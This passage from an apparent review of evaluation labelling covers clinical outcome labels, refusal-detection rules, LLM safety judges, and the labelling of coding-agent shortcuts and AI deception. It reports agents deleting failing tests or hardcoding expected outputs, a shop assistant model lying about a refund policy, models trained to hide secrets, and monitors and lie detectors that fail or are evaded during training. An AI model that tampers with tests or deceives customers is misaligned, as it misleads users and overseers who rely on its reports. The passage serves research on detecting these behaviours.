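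Limited inputs may also explain part of the trade-off. The models used nine early predictors, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, while the experts also saw brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Suppose 100 patients look the same on the nine predictors. Of the 40 certain cases, 60 percent recovered, and the experts give the other 60 patients an average 5 percent chance of recovery. Both figures could be right if the two groups' scans differ, but a model without the scans must give all 100 patients the same prediction.

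### Clinicians' suspicion as a shortcut

Doctors' expectations can enter a model through its inputs as well as its labels. One of the nine predictors was whether the patient had a cardiac catheterisation, a procedure to examine or treat the heart. Doctors performed it on 41 percent of the patients who recovered, 11 percent of those with an observed poor outcome and 13 percent of the uncertain cases. This predictor may identify patients with a treatable heart problem, but doctors may also have been more willing to perform the procedure on patients they expected to wake.

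The sepsis model that used antibiotic orders had a similar problem. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that checks for information from the future do not catch such traces of clinicians' suspicion, because an order for a blood test is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. These traces can be very informative. In data on about 42.9 million hospital stays, models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity performed nearly as well as published models that used full records.

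An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, had an ROC-AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also removed predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. An updated version's ROC-AUC barely changed in a similar comparison, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that excluding later predictions also changes the mix of patients and the share who develop sepsis, so the early version's whole drop cannot be attributed to clinicians' suspicion.

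They ask developers to answer two questions before deployment. Does the information behind the model's performance exist at the stage when clinicians most need help? And has anyone shown that the model still works when that information is missing, for example at a hospital that orders fewer tests? For the stronger claim that a model recognises a change in a patient before the clinicians do, they propose three tests:

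1. Establish when the change became recognisable, using validated rules or reviewers who see only the records available at each moment. The reviewers must not know the later care, the outcome or the model's output.
2. Compare the model's predictions with this reference, and count its false alarms.
3. Compare the time of the model's first alert with the first recorded sign of clinical suspicion, such as an order for a blood culture. Repeat this with other signs.

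Suppose reviewers find no recognisable change at 06:00 but find one at 12:00, and the team orders a culture at 18:00, its first recorded suspicion. An alert at 09:00 might be a forecast or a recognition, because the change became recognisable at an unknown time between 06:00 and 12:00. An alert at 14:00 comes four hours before the culture order, and an alert at 19:00 comes after the team has acted.

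Yang and colleagues report no trial of these tests. The tests are also limited because a doctor may worry about a patient for hours before ordering anything, so an alert that precedes the order may still come after the doctor's first suspicion.

### Options for a developer

The 1,000 invented patients with the worrying scan show how much the handling of unseen outcomes can matter. Doctors continued treatment for 50, of whom eight recovered, and withdrew it from 950, of whom 92 would have recovered with continued treatment. The true recovery rate with treatment is therefore 10 percent. For the 950, the table uses an assumed expert estimate that averages a 4 percent chance of recovery with treatment.

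| Option | Estimated recovery rate | What it assumes about the 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 16% | They would have done as well as the 50 |
| Impute "did not recover" | 0.8% | No withdrawal prevented a recovery |
| Ask experts | 4.6% | The experts are right on average |
| Report a range | 0.8% to 95.8% | Nothing |

Excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn fails here because doctors continued treatment for the most promising patients. It is also impractical because the model must make predictions for all patients at admission, when nobody knows whose treatment will later be withdrawn. Imputing outcomes from similar patients whose treatment continued would give the same 16 percent if the scan were the only information available.

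The full range is valid but often too wide to guide a decision. In the cohort of Elmer and colleagues, it runs from 26 to 86 percent. Using the lowest and highest expert estimates for each patient would narrow it, but this assumes that the truth lies between them. A developer can also train models under several assumptions, as Schoeffer and colleagues did, and show the spread of predictions for each patient. A wide spread could prompt a second opinion. Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest predicting something observable, such as how experts judged similar cases in the past. The doctor would then see a summary of expert opinion that is not presented as the patient's chance of recovery.

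Hospitals can also reduce the number of unseen outcomes by waiting longer before withdrawing life support. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes an international trial in which doctors are told not to withdraw life support on neurological grounds alone in the first 72 hours. At the hospital that Elmer and colleagues studied, a quarter of such withdrawals happened within 37 hours. A 72-hour rule would still miss some recoveries, because a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake, and that figure excludes anyone who would have woken later had treatment continued.

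Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, studied patients from several centres who did not have life support withdrawn. Such studies can compare predictions with what happened. Expectations may still affect the outcome because, as Elmer and colleagues point out, doctors may treat patients less intensively if they expect them to do badly.

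## Labelling observable AI behaviour with rules, tests and model judges

AI evaluators have an advantage over the doctors in the previous section because they have the full response on record and can repeat the request under other conditions. They can usually see from the output whether a model refused a request or deleted a failing test. It is harder to find a labeller that responds to the behaviour itself rather than to words that often accompany it.

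### Keyword rules for refusals

The simplest labeller marks a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". The table shows how such a rule labels four invented replies to the question "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?"

| Reply | Keyword rule | Human reader |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal |
| "I'm sorry, I can't promise this works on silk. Blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it in cold water." | Refusal | Full answer |
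| "Stains can be upsetting. A dry cleaner would know what to do." | Answer | Deflection |
| "Blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it in cold water." | Answer | Full answer |

The second reply opens with a disclaimer and then complies fully. Mislabelling it as a refusal makes the model look overcautious when the question is harmless, but would make the model look safe if the request were dangerous.

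Suppose two models each refuse 100 of 1,000 harmless questions, and the rule catches 95 of each model's refusals. The first model also opens 90 of its 900 answers with an apology, and the rule wrongly counts these as refusals. The second model never apologises. The measured refusal rates are 18.5 percent ((95 + 90) / 1,000) and 9.5 percent, although the true rates are equal. The difference comes from label bias, so asking more questions would not remove it.

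To detect refusals, Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, searched the first 400 characters of each response for a fixed list of patterns. This avoids counting an apology late in a long answer as a refusal, but it also misses cases where the model starts to answer and then declines. They call the result "measured" refusal and state that it does not show whether a response was safe or helpful. Keyword rules are now mostly used only to count refusals. To decide whether a response is harmful, researchers usually use LLM judges, which Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, describe as the de facto standard.

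### Judges on unfamiliar responses

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a fixed test set. Schwinn and colleagues examined what happens when the responses come from other models, concern other topics or follow prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They collected four models' responses to 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. An initial judge picked out the responses that looked harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A response rated 3 or more counted as harmful, even if its instructions would not work.

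Four other judges then labelled a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. Their accuracy was only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and it depended on which model had written the response. When the requests were plain, one judge correctly labelled 45 percent of the responses from a Llama model and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. Another judge's ROC-AUC on the Llama responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers had prompted the model.

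These figures describe difficult cases, because people rated only responses that the initial judge had flagged, which excluded most plain refusals. A judge can therefore agree closely with people in an ordinary validation and still perform near chance in this study. For example, a judge that correctly labels 800 plain refusals and 55 percent of 200 harder responses has an overall accuracy of 91 percent. The selection may also have made the other judges look worse, because different judges are likely to mislabel the same harmless responses. The study does not separate this effect from the effects of new models, topics and prompts.

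The difficult cases still matter, because they largely determine how much harm an evaluator reports. According to the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, which is 22 percent. (The paper attaches 78 percent to this group, but it also reports that higher ratings were rarer, which fits the lower figure.)

False alarms accumulate when an evaluator collects many responses to the same request and reports a failure if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In one comparison, the prompting method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after Schwinn and colleagues accounted for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before concluding that the model failed.

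Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them made the same mistake. Schwinn and colleagues also released a set of 41 requests on which the judges did best, with an average accuracy of 70 percent. Part of this improvement comes from choosing the requests by the judges' accuracy on the same data. Using only these requests also changes what the benchmark measures. If judges recognise explicit violence more easily than subtle propaganda, the benchmark will provide little information about how models handle propaganda.

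### Shortcuts in code and whether they succeed

An evaluator can run a program against tests, but a coding agent that can edit the tests may pass by deleting the one that fails. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) released 173,561 labelled runs in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, tried to solve programming problems in up to three turns. In some runs the model could edit the visible test file, and in others it could change only its solution. Each problem also had 12 hidden test cases.

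Every run has two labels. The act label is positive if the final files show a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests or writing the expected outputs directly into the program. The outcome label is positive if the shortcut also worked, meaning the run passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The table gives five invented runs.

| What the agent did | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Act | Outcome |
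|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the program | Pass | Pass | No | No |
| Wrote an honest program that fails on unusual inputs | Pass | Fail | No | No |
| Deleted the only failing test | Pass | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted one failing test and left another | Fail | Fail | Yes | No |
| Wrote a correct program but added special answers for the visible inputs | Pass | Pass | Yes | No |

The third and fourth agents did the same thing and differ only in the number of remaining tests. Hidden tests alone cannot identify a shortcut either, because the honest program in the second row fails them and the shortcut in the last row passes. Hidden-test results serve as evidence for labelling and evaluation, but the monitors that Jiang and colleagues trained on the labels never received those results.

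The choice of label made a large difference when the agent could edit the tests. Among 15,200 such held-out runs, 2,478 contained a shortcut, but only 333 of these succeeded. The outcome label therefore put 87 percent of the shortcuts in the same class as honest work. Monitors trained on it often ranked shortcuts below honest attempts at the same problem, with ROC-AUCs from 0.13 to 0.65. Monitors of the same types trained on the act label scored at least 0.94. The difference remained when the researchers trained both versions only on runs with editable tests and gave them the same number of positive examples. It was smaller when the tests were read-only, because most shortcuts in those runs succeeded.

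To produce the act label, the large model GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 runs using the problem, the original and final files, and the test results. A rule labelled the other 36,661 runs negative because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged.

An earlier version of the labels relied more heavily on rules. It sent a run to the judge only if the run had passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and it skipped very short solutions. These rules were reasonable for finding successful shortcuts but missed many failed ones. When the researchers had more runs judged, they found another 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. Thousands of these runs had emptied the test file or removed most of its contents without producing a solution. In a sample of 901 runs that still have only the rule's label, five contained shortcuts, which suggests that about 200 remain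 undetected.

The act label does not show that an agent disobeyed anyone. The prompts included an instruction to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and the read-only version explicitly allowed programs that printed the expected answers. With a neutral prompt, the share of read-only runs with shortcuts fell from 22 to 0.9 percent. With editable tests, removing "by any means necessary" made little difference, as the share was 16 percent with the phrase and 20 percent without it. The label also does not show whether an agent meant to deceive, which needs other evidence.

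### What agreement between labellers can show

Jiang and colleagues checked the act label against a second model and a human annotator. The second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9 percent of 107,035 runs from earlier collections. The annotator, who had not seen the labels, agreed with 97.0 percent of them in an audit of 305 runs. The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made every final decision.

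When two labellers give different yes-or-no labels, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement on 4.1 percent of runs means their error rates add up to at least 4.1 percent. One or both must therefore be wrong on about 2 percent of runs or more. The agreement rate sets no upper limit on their errors, because the models also agree when they make the same mistake. Both models followed the same instructions, so the result is good evidence that different models can apply this definition consistently. It is weaker evidence that they apply it correctly, and it does not cover the completed set of labels.

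The audit provides more independent evidence, although the annotator's assistant could have passed on a model's misreading of the code. Of the nine disagreements between the annotator and the judge, two were clear mistakes by the judge and two were borderline. In the other five, the agent had changed the expected outputs or made the test file invalid, and the annotator did not count this as a shortcut, so most of the disagreement was over what counts as one. The annotator and the judge agreed on the exact category of behaviour in only 78.5 percent of runs, so the labels are less suitable for separating types of shortcut.

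The annotator also confirmed all 30 rule-labelled negatives in the audit. This is weak evidence by itself, because even if one in 20 such labels were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about 21 percent of the time (0.95³⁰). The audit deliberately included every category, so its 97 percent is not an estimate for the whole collection. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the audit as a check, not a measurement of the error rate.

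These limits also apply to the accuracy of the monitors. The best monitor that needed no extra model call combined the agent's internal activations with simple features of the final files. Its ROC-AUC of 0.997 measures how well it reproduces the judge's labels on new problems. Some of its features came from comparing the original and final tests, a comparison the judge had also used. A simple model with 15 such features reached 0.988 on runs with editable tests. The study of emergency patients had a similar overlap.

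### Combining 33 verifiers to choose an answer

An evaluator who has many imperfect labellers can combine them with a label model. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, did this in a system called Weaver, which chooses the best of many answers to a question. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The labellers were 33 LLM judges and reward models (models that developers train to score responses). Weaver has four steps:

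1. Convert the scores into yes-or-no votes and discard verifiers that seem too unreliable.
2. Use true labels for 1 percent of the questions, about five to ten of them, to estimate the share of answers that are correct.
3. Find the error rates that best reproduce how often the verifiers accept answers, individually and in pairs.
4. Combine the votes into a probability for each answer and choose the answer with the highest.

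The third step assumes conditional independence. If π is the share of correct answers, s is the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then for verifiers 1 and 2

share of answers both accept = π × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂

Suppose 60 percent of answers are correct. The first verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and the second accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. The two should then agree in accepting 48 percent of all answers (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4). Weaver starts from the observed votes and adjusts its estimates of the unknown error rates until such predictions match them. Unlike the simplest triplet formula, this method allows a verifier to be better at recognising correct answers than wrong ones.

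The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Method | Average of four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 | 42.9 |
| Most common answer out of 100 | 72.2 | 47.4 |
| Weaver | 87.7 | 72.1 |
| A correct answer whenever one exists | 91.9 | 81.0 |

Weaver closed almost four-fifths of the gap between choosing the most common answer and choosing perfectly. But most of that improvement may come from using verifiers at all, because choosing the most common answer uses none. Comparing Weaver with a plain average of the same verifiers' scores is a better test of the label model, and Weaver beat that average by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points. Adding verifiers brought diminishing returns, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to biases the verifiers share on hard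 questions.

Weaver needs few true labels, but how few depends on the version of the method. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe a version that groups questions by the observed share of correct answers and fits a separate model to each group. A user without an answer key would need another way to estimate that share. Weaver's probabilities can also serve as labels for training an end model. A network with about 400 million parameters learned to predict them and kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy, with a small fraction of the compute needed to run 33 verifiers. The researchers trained and tested the network on different parts of the same benchmarks, so the result does not show that it would work on a new subject.

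### Finding errors in an answer key

Benchmark scores depend on an answer key, which may contain mistakes. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, looked for such mistakes in benchmarks in which a model translates a question into a database query. A model receives credit if its query returns the same result as the task's reference query, so when the reference is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong.

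SALUS prompts four language models to write queries and then applies 44 labelling functions. Some compare the results of these queries with those of the reference query, and others compare the structure of the queries. A third group checks the reference query against the question, for example whether "how many" corresponds to a counting operation. One additional function summarises the other functions' votes.

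The label model from the Snorkel software combines the votes, and SALUS keeps the 250 tasks that look most clearly correct and the 250 that look most clearly wrong. It learns from these tasks when to trust each language model. For example, one model might be reliable except when a query joins several tables. The final stage combines the four models' verdicts with these reliability estimates. Training uses no true labels. For testing, the researchers checked 298 tasks by hand and found 166 errors. The table shows F1 scores for finding errors.

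| Method | All 298 tasks | 200 randomly chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the four models | 0.890 | 0.784 |
| Label model alone | 0.890 | 0.803 |
| Full system | 0.919 | 0.855 |
| Full system, with test tasks excluded from its training | 0.896 | 0.822 |

The label model alone was no better than a majority vote on the full test set, and most of the improvement came from learning when to trust each model. In the normal setting, SALUS can train on its own labels for the test tasks. This is legitimate for someone auditing a fixed benchmark, since those labels are not the true labels. But when Zhou and colleagues excluded the test tasks from training, SALUS's advantage over a majority vote on all 298 tasks almost disappeared.

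The random sample is also the fairer test, because the way the other tasks were chosen favours a system that compares results. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the reference queries for those tasks, and the researchers kept only the tasks where the change altered the query's result. The reference labels also involved judgement. The two annotators agreed on 86 percent of the tasks before senior researchers settled the disagreements.

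The mistakes SALUS missed show why its four language models are not independent checks. It found 127 of 134 plain errors in the queries. It also found all 14 ambiguous questions, which the models tended to interpret differently, but only four of seven errors caused by inconsistent data. All four models query the same database, so they can return the same wrong result as the reference.

Zhou and colleagues also report that votes from different groups of labelling functions had an average correlation of only 0.08, which they interpret as evidence that the groups complement each other. A low correlation can also mean that some rules are weak, because accurate rules should agree fairly often. If two rules were each right 80 percent of the time on balanced classes and made errors independently, their votes would have a correlation of 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). The rules that compared the question with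 the reference scored only 0.61 when used alone, while marking every task as an error would have scored 0.72. Removing them still lowered the full system's score from 0.919 to 0.902, so they helped in combination.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37 percent of the reference queries are wrong in the November 2025 development set of BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and about 27 percent in the development set of Spider, another benchmark. These estimates adjust for the system's measured error rates.

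### Labels that become training data

A labeller's mistakes matter more when its labels also help to train the system it evaluates. Jiang and colleagues trained their coding agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for passing the visible tests and subtracting a penalty when a monitor detected a shortcut. Without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of passing solutions used shortcuts. The share was 81 percent with the weakest penalty and 1 to 5 percent with a strong penalty based on the agent's internal activations. With the strong penalty, the share of all attempts that were honest and also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6 percent to 16–17 percent. This increase is useful evidence because it relies on the hidden tests as well as the judge.

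A classifier based on word frequencies failed when the researchers used it for the penalty. During training, its ROC-AUC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and it gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts. Most of these programs no longer contained comments. Training had changed the wording the classifier relied on, and shortcuts returned to 46 percent of passing solutions. A labeller that is accurate before training may therefore fail as a training signal.

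Lyu and Rahmani used rules to produce labels for safety training. A language model first records facts about a request, such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and about each of two responses, such as whether it is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules turn these facts into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
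4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict is labelled as preferred. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair gets no label.

Anyone can reproduce each label from the stored facts without running the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani also used a program to prove that no two rules can give the same response conflicting verdicts. But the recorded facts can still be wrong. Suppose a student asks what a privacy law covers. Privacy counts as a sensitive topic, but the request is for learning and does not ask for steps, so an answer is helpful compliance and a refusal is unjustified. If the model wrongly records that the student asked for steps, the answer becomes harmful compliance and the refusal becomes justified, so a single error reverses which response is preferred.

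This error was common. Lyu and Rahmani compared the recorded facts with the most common answer of six human raters on 200 requests. The model wrongly recorded a request for steps in 43 of 182 usable cases and never missed one. For eight requests, it wrote a refusal or a supportive message instead of completing the form. All eight were among the 22 that the dataset marked as harmful and related to self-harm, so the missing labels were concentrated in one of the most sensitive groups. Nobody checked the facts recorded about the responses.

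Lyu and Rahmani compared these labels with an LLM judge's by prompting the same language model to give verdicts directly. The two methods preferred the same response in 350 of 443 pairs and opposite responses in the other 93. They then trained a model five times on each set of labels and measured refusals with their pattern-based detector.

| Test requests | Refusals with rule-derived labels | Refusals with judge labels |
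|---|---|---|
| 1,319 harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones | 40.5% | 45.6% |
| 655 toxic requests | 85.0% | 84.8% |

The difference on harmless requests was consistent across the five training runs, while the difference on toxic requests was too small to detect. These results do not show that rules are generally better than judges, because the pairs came from the rule-based system's selection and Lyu and Rahmani designed the comparison after seeing their main results.

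They also acknowledge that the refusal detector limits their conclusions. A response classified as a refusal may still contain unsafe material, and a response not classified as one may offer a safe alternative to a toxic request. An answer to a harmless request may also be incomplete or unhelpful. About 71 percent of the responses to harmless requests reached the length limit after training on rule-derived labels, compared with 66 percent after training on judge labels. The five-point difference in refusals corresponds to about 67 requests per training run. The rule-derived labels may have led the model to answer more questions, or to open fewer answers with an apology. Reading the complete responses to the requests on which the two models differed could show which of these happened.

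## Labelling deception and other behaviour defined by intent

Suppose a shop uses a language model as its support assistant, and the prompt mentions that the shop is trying to reduce refunds. A customer asks for a refund on headphones she bought last week and has opened. The shop's written policy, which the model can read, allows this within 30 days. In its reasoning, the model writes that the headphones are open, the shop wants fewer refunds and store credit is an option. It then tells the customer that the shop cannot refund opened headphones, and offers store credit.

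An evaluator can confirm that the reply is false by checking it against the policy. But the reply is a lie only if the model internally represented the refund as available when it replied, and it is strategic deception only if the model also aimed to make the customer believe otherwise. The transcript could look the same whether the model lied, misread the policy, took the remark about refunds as a change to the policy, treated the remark as an order, or played a mean shop assistant in what it took to be a test.

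Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. An observer who knows any two of the following, a system's beliefs, its goals and its actions, can often infer the third. For example, if a hungry dog walks past a bag of food, it probably does not know what is inside. An observer of a language model is unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A chatbot that only writes text also takes no other actions that an observer could compare with its claims.

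Asking more people to read the transcript is unlikely to settle the matter, because human judges detect deception with only 54 to 60 percent accuracy, according to *Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026). Research on human deception has similar trouble with labels. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) collects 41 datasets and classes the ground truth in 22 of them as "clear but non-verifiable".

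### Proxies for deception

Evaluators therefore label something they can observe or arrange.

| Proxy | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying: the prompt orders the model to lie about something it otherwise answers correctly | Ability and willingness to follow such an order | Whether the model would deceive anyone without the order |
| Role play: the prompt describes a character with a reason to lie | False statements under pressure within a story | Whether the model aims to mislead a real person |
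| Contradiction: the reply conflicts with the model's earlier answer or with facts in the prompt | False statements that ignorance does not easily explain | Misleading statements that are true, and changes of belief between the two answers |
| Training to hide something: developers fine-tune a model to have a secret and deny it | Denials that need no special prompt | Whether the model represents the secret or has only learned the denial |
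| Hidden facts: a program compares the model's claim or action with facts that the other party cannot see | False claims and harmful advice, on a large scale | The difference between a mistake and a plan |

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a strict form of the contradiction proxy, labelling a response deceptive if the earlier context directly contradicts it. Such a rule is easy to apply but can miss deception that a reader would notice. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in AI systems. A church's assistant admitted that the staff knew about rodents in the building, then invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK counted the answer as honest because it tested only whether the assistant denied that the staff knew.

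Combining these proxies in a label model would not solve the problem. Several of them respond to false statements, so they could agree because a statement is false, just as the earlier rules could agree because they shared a proxy.

### The argument that clear examples are missing

To test a deception detector, an evaluator needs transcripts that are clearly deceptive and others that are clearly honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has suitable examples of strategic deception. They focus on this kind because a strategically deceptive system might behave well during every test, whereas developers can often measure and correct simpler kinds, such as flattery, from behaviour alone.

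One obstacle is telling a strategy, such as a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the opponent will believe, from a reflex, such as an opossum playing dead. A model that developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting by reflex. To test this, an evaluator has to vary what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes. In the shop example, the evaluator could repeat the conversation with a customer who quotes the refund policy. If the model made the same claim to her, this would be some evidence of a reflex, although a model that deceives strategically but badly might do the same.

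Role play also makes deception hard to label. In one MASK scenario, the model is a guard at a facility for classified material and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer. It rarely named a safety researcher for prompts from real applications. Asking may have led the model to consider whether the scene was artificial, but it wrote the physical descriptions without that question.

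A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They later told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. This almost always made the model identify itself as Gemini again after MASK prompts, but rarely after the Qwen prompts. They conclude that the model had probably adopted the new identity, so its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. They reject the explanation that it was obeying its prompt, because a prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. However, an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end, so the comparison does not fully rule out obedience.

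Several of these problems arise in a test that asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The user claims that a correct answer will help to build a weapon and demands a single letter. An early version counted a wrong answer as deception if the model could otherwise answer correctly. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then said it had done so deliberately to frustrate the user, which is hardly an attempt to deceive.

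The answer key for this test is also doubtful. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had another model check the later version's labels for Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with the answer key in 34 percent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled as honest. It can make mistakes too, but an error in the key can cause a true answer to be labelled as a lie.

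### Five partial solutions

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these obstacles and judge them useful but insufficient:

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of intent.** These are easier to produce, and the evaluator no longer has to establish an aim. But the label still depends on what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line spoken in a story counts.
- **Use the model's written reasoning.** A stated plan to mislead usually makes the label clear. However, this method labels deception as honest if the model does not write the plan down, and future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it.
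- **Fine-tune a belief into the model.** Training on documents that present a claim as true sometimes implants the belief and sometimes fails, so the evaluator still has to check. Checking is harder if the model has also learned not to confess.
- **Study behaviour in realistic tasks.** An agent's actions can contradict its words, which gives better evidence of its beliefs. But a complicated task also allows more innocent explanations.
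- **Hope that detectors generalise from simple cases.** They might, but confirming this requires the missing examples.

The argument is that existing tests cannot establish that detectors work on strategic deception, not that detectors fail. It also matters less for some purposes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will help auditors find bad behaviour, from a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs. A shop that wants to stop a model from making false statements about refunds can label those statements without deciding what the model intended, but a developer who wants to claim that a model has no hidden goal needs stronger evidence.

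### Attempts to do better in 2026

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, which tests customer-service agents in situations like the one with the headphones. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the policy gives the customer. Only cases it answers correctly count towards the results. The model then talks to a simulated customer and has either a business incentive to deny the claim or an explicit order to deny it and give a false explanation. A program records a lie only if an LLM judge quotes the false statement.

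The 18 models lied in about 25 percent of cases on average with only the incentive and 69 percent with the order. When the simulated customer started with little trust in the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9 percent of cases with the incentive and 88 percent with the order. The rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro were 53 and 86 percent, while GPT-5.5 did not lie in either condition. Instructed lying is therefore a poor proxy for a model's tendency to lie without an order.

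The knowledge check makes ignorance a much less likely explanation, but it covers only the customer's entitlement, not other claims such as an invented fee. It also cannot show whether the model treated the customer as real or took the incentive as an implied order. The researchers looked for signs of the entitlement inside two models as well, but they warn that these signals do not directly measure belief or intent.

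Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, give no instructions to deceive and use a program to produce the labels. In one of their five settings, a guide earns money for each instruction it gives to someone in a maze, and any recommended move that is not on a shortest path is labelled deceptive. They acknowledge that this rule does not distinguish poor navigation from deceptive intent, and that their labels describe actions rather than intentions.

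They also examine how each deceptive answer came about. They keep the model's reasoning up to a given sentence, generate 50 continuations and count how many end in deception. If adding one sentence raises the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points, they treat that sentence as a point of commitment. Such a sentence is better evidence of a decision than a bad move alone. Most human readers predicted deception in 79 percent of examples when the excerpt included the sentence, and in 26 percent when it stopped just before. But only 16 to 58 percent of the deceptive traces, depending on the model, contained such a jump. A jump also shows only when deception became likely, not what the model was aiming at.

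Cooney and colleagues address the problem of reflexes most directly. They surveyed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the hidden beliefs. They then trained 13 models of their own, some of which treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. They kept only transcripts in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where a word's correct ending can depend on the speaker's gender. Their newer gender models acted on the trained belief in 78 percent of such tests, compared with 49 percent for an earlier model from another team.

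A model that had memorised only a denial would not be expected to choose feminine endings, so these tests are good evidence of more than a memorised response. They do not fully resolve Smith and colleagues' concern, because the training examples included written reasoning, and the models may have learned to produce that reasoning without relying on it. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that someone knows how to detect. Finally, their definition of lying does not require an intention to deceive, so the tests provide little evidence about what the models intended.

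Their results show how much the proxy matters. Three detectors that did not read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies induced by a prompt. On the trained models, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is the score from guessing. An LLM judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected transcripts with revealing reasoning.

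The fall has more than one cause. One detector was a probe, a classifier that uses a model's internal activations. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, but its ROC-AUC was still 0.75, so part of the problem was its cut-off. The probe also performed at chance when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so training alone cannot explain its failure.

### One transcript, three labels

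If the shop's model had correctly answered a neutral question about the headphones before the conversation began, its reply in the conversation would get a different label under each of three reasonable definitions.

| Definition | Label for the headphones reply |
|---|---|
| Instruction: deceptive if the prompt orders a lie, otherwise honest | Honest |
| Contradiction: deceptive if the reply conflicts with the model's neutral answer, otherwise honest | Deceptive |
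| Stated plan: deceptive if the reasoning contains a plan to mislead, honest if it shows an attempt to answer accurately, otherwise no label | No label |

Now suppose an evaluator tests a detector on 1,000 transcripts of four kinds.

| Kind of transcript | Number | Flagged | Instruction | Contradiction | Stated plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that follows an order, with a plan in the reasoning | 200 | 180 | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
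| False claim without an order or a stated plan, as with the headphones | 200 | 60 | Honest | Deceptive | No label |
| True but misleading answer, with a plan in the reasoning but no order | 100 | 40 | Honest | Honest | Deceptive |
| Accurate answer, with reasoning that aims at accuracy | 500 | 20 | Honest | Honest | Honest |

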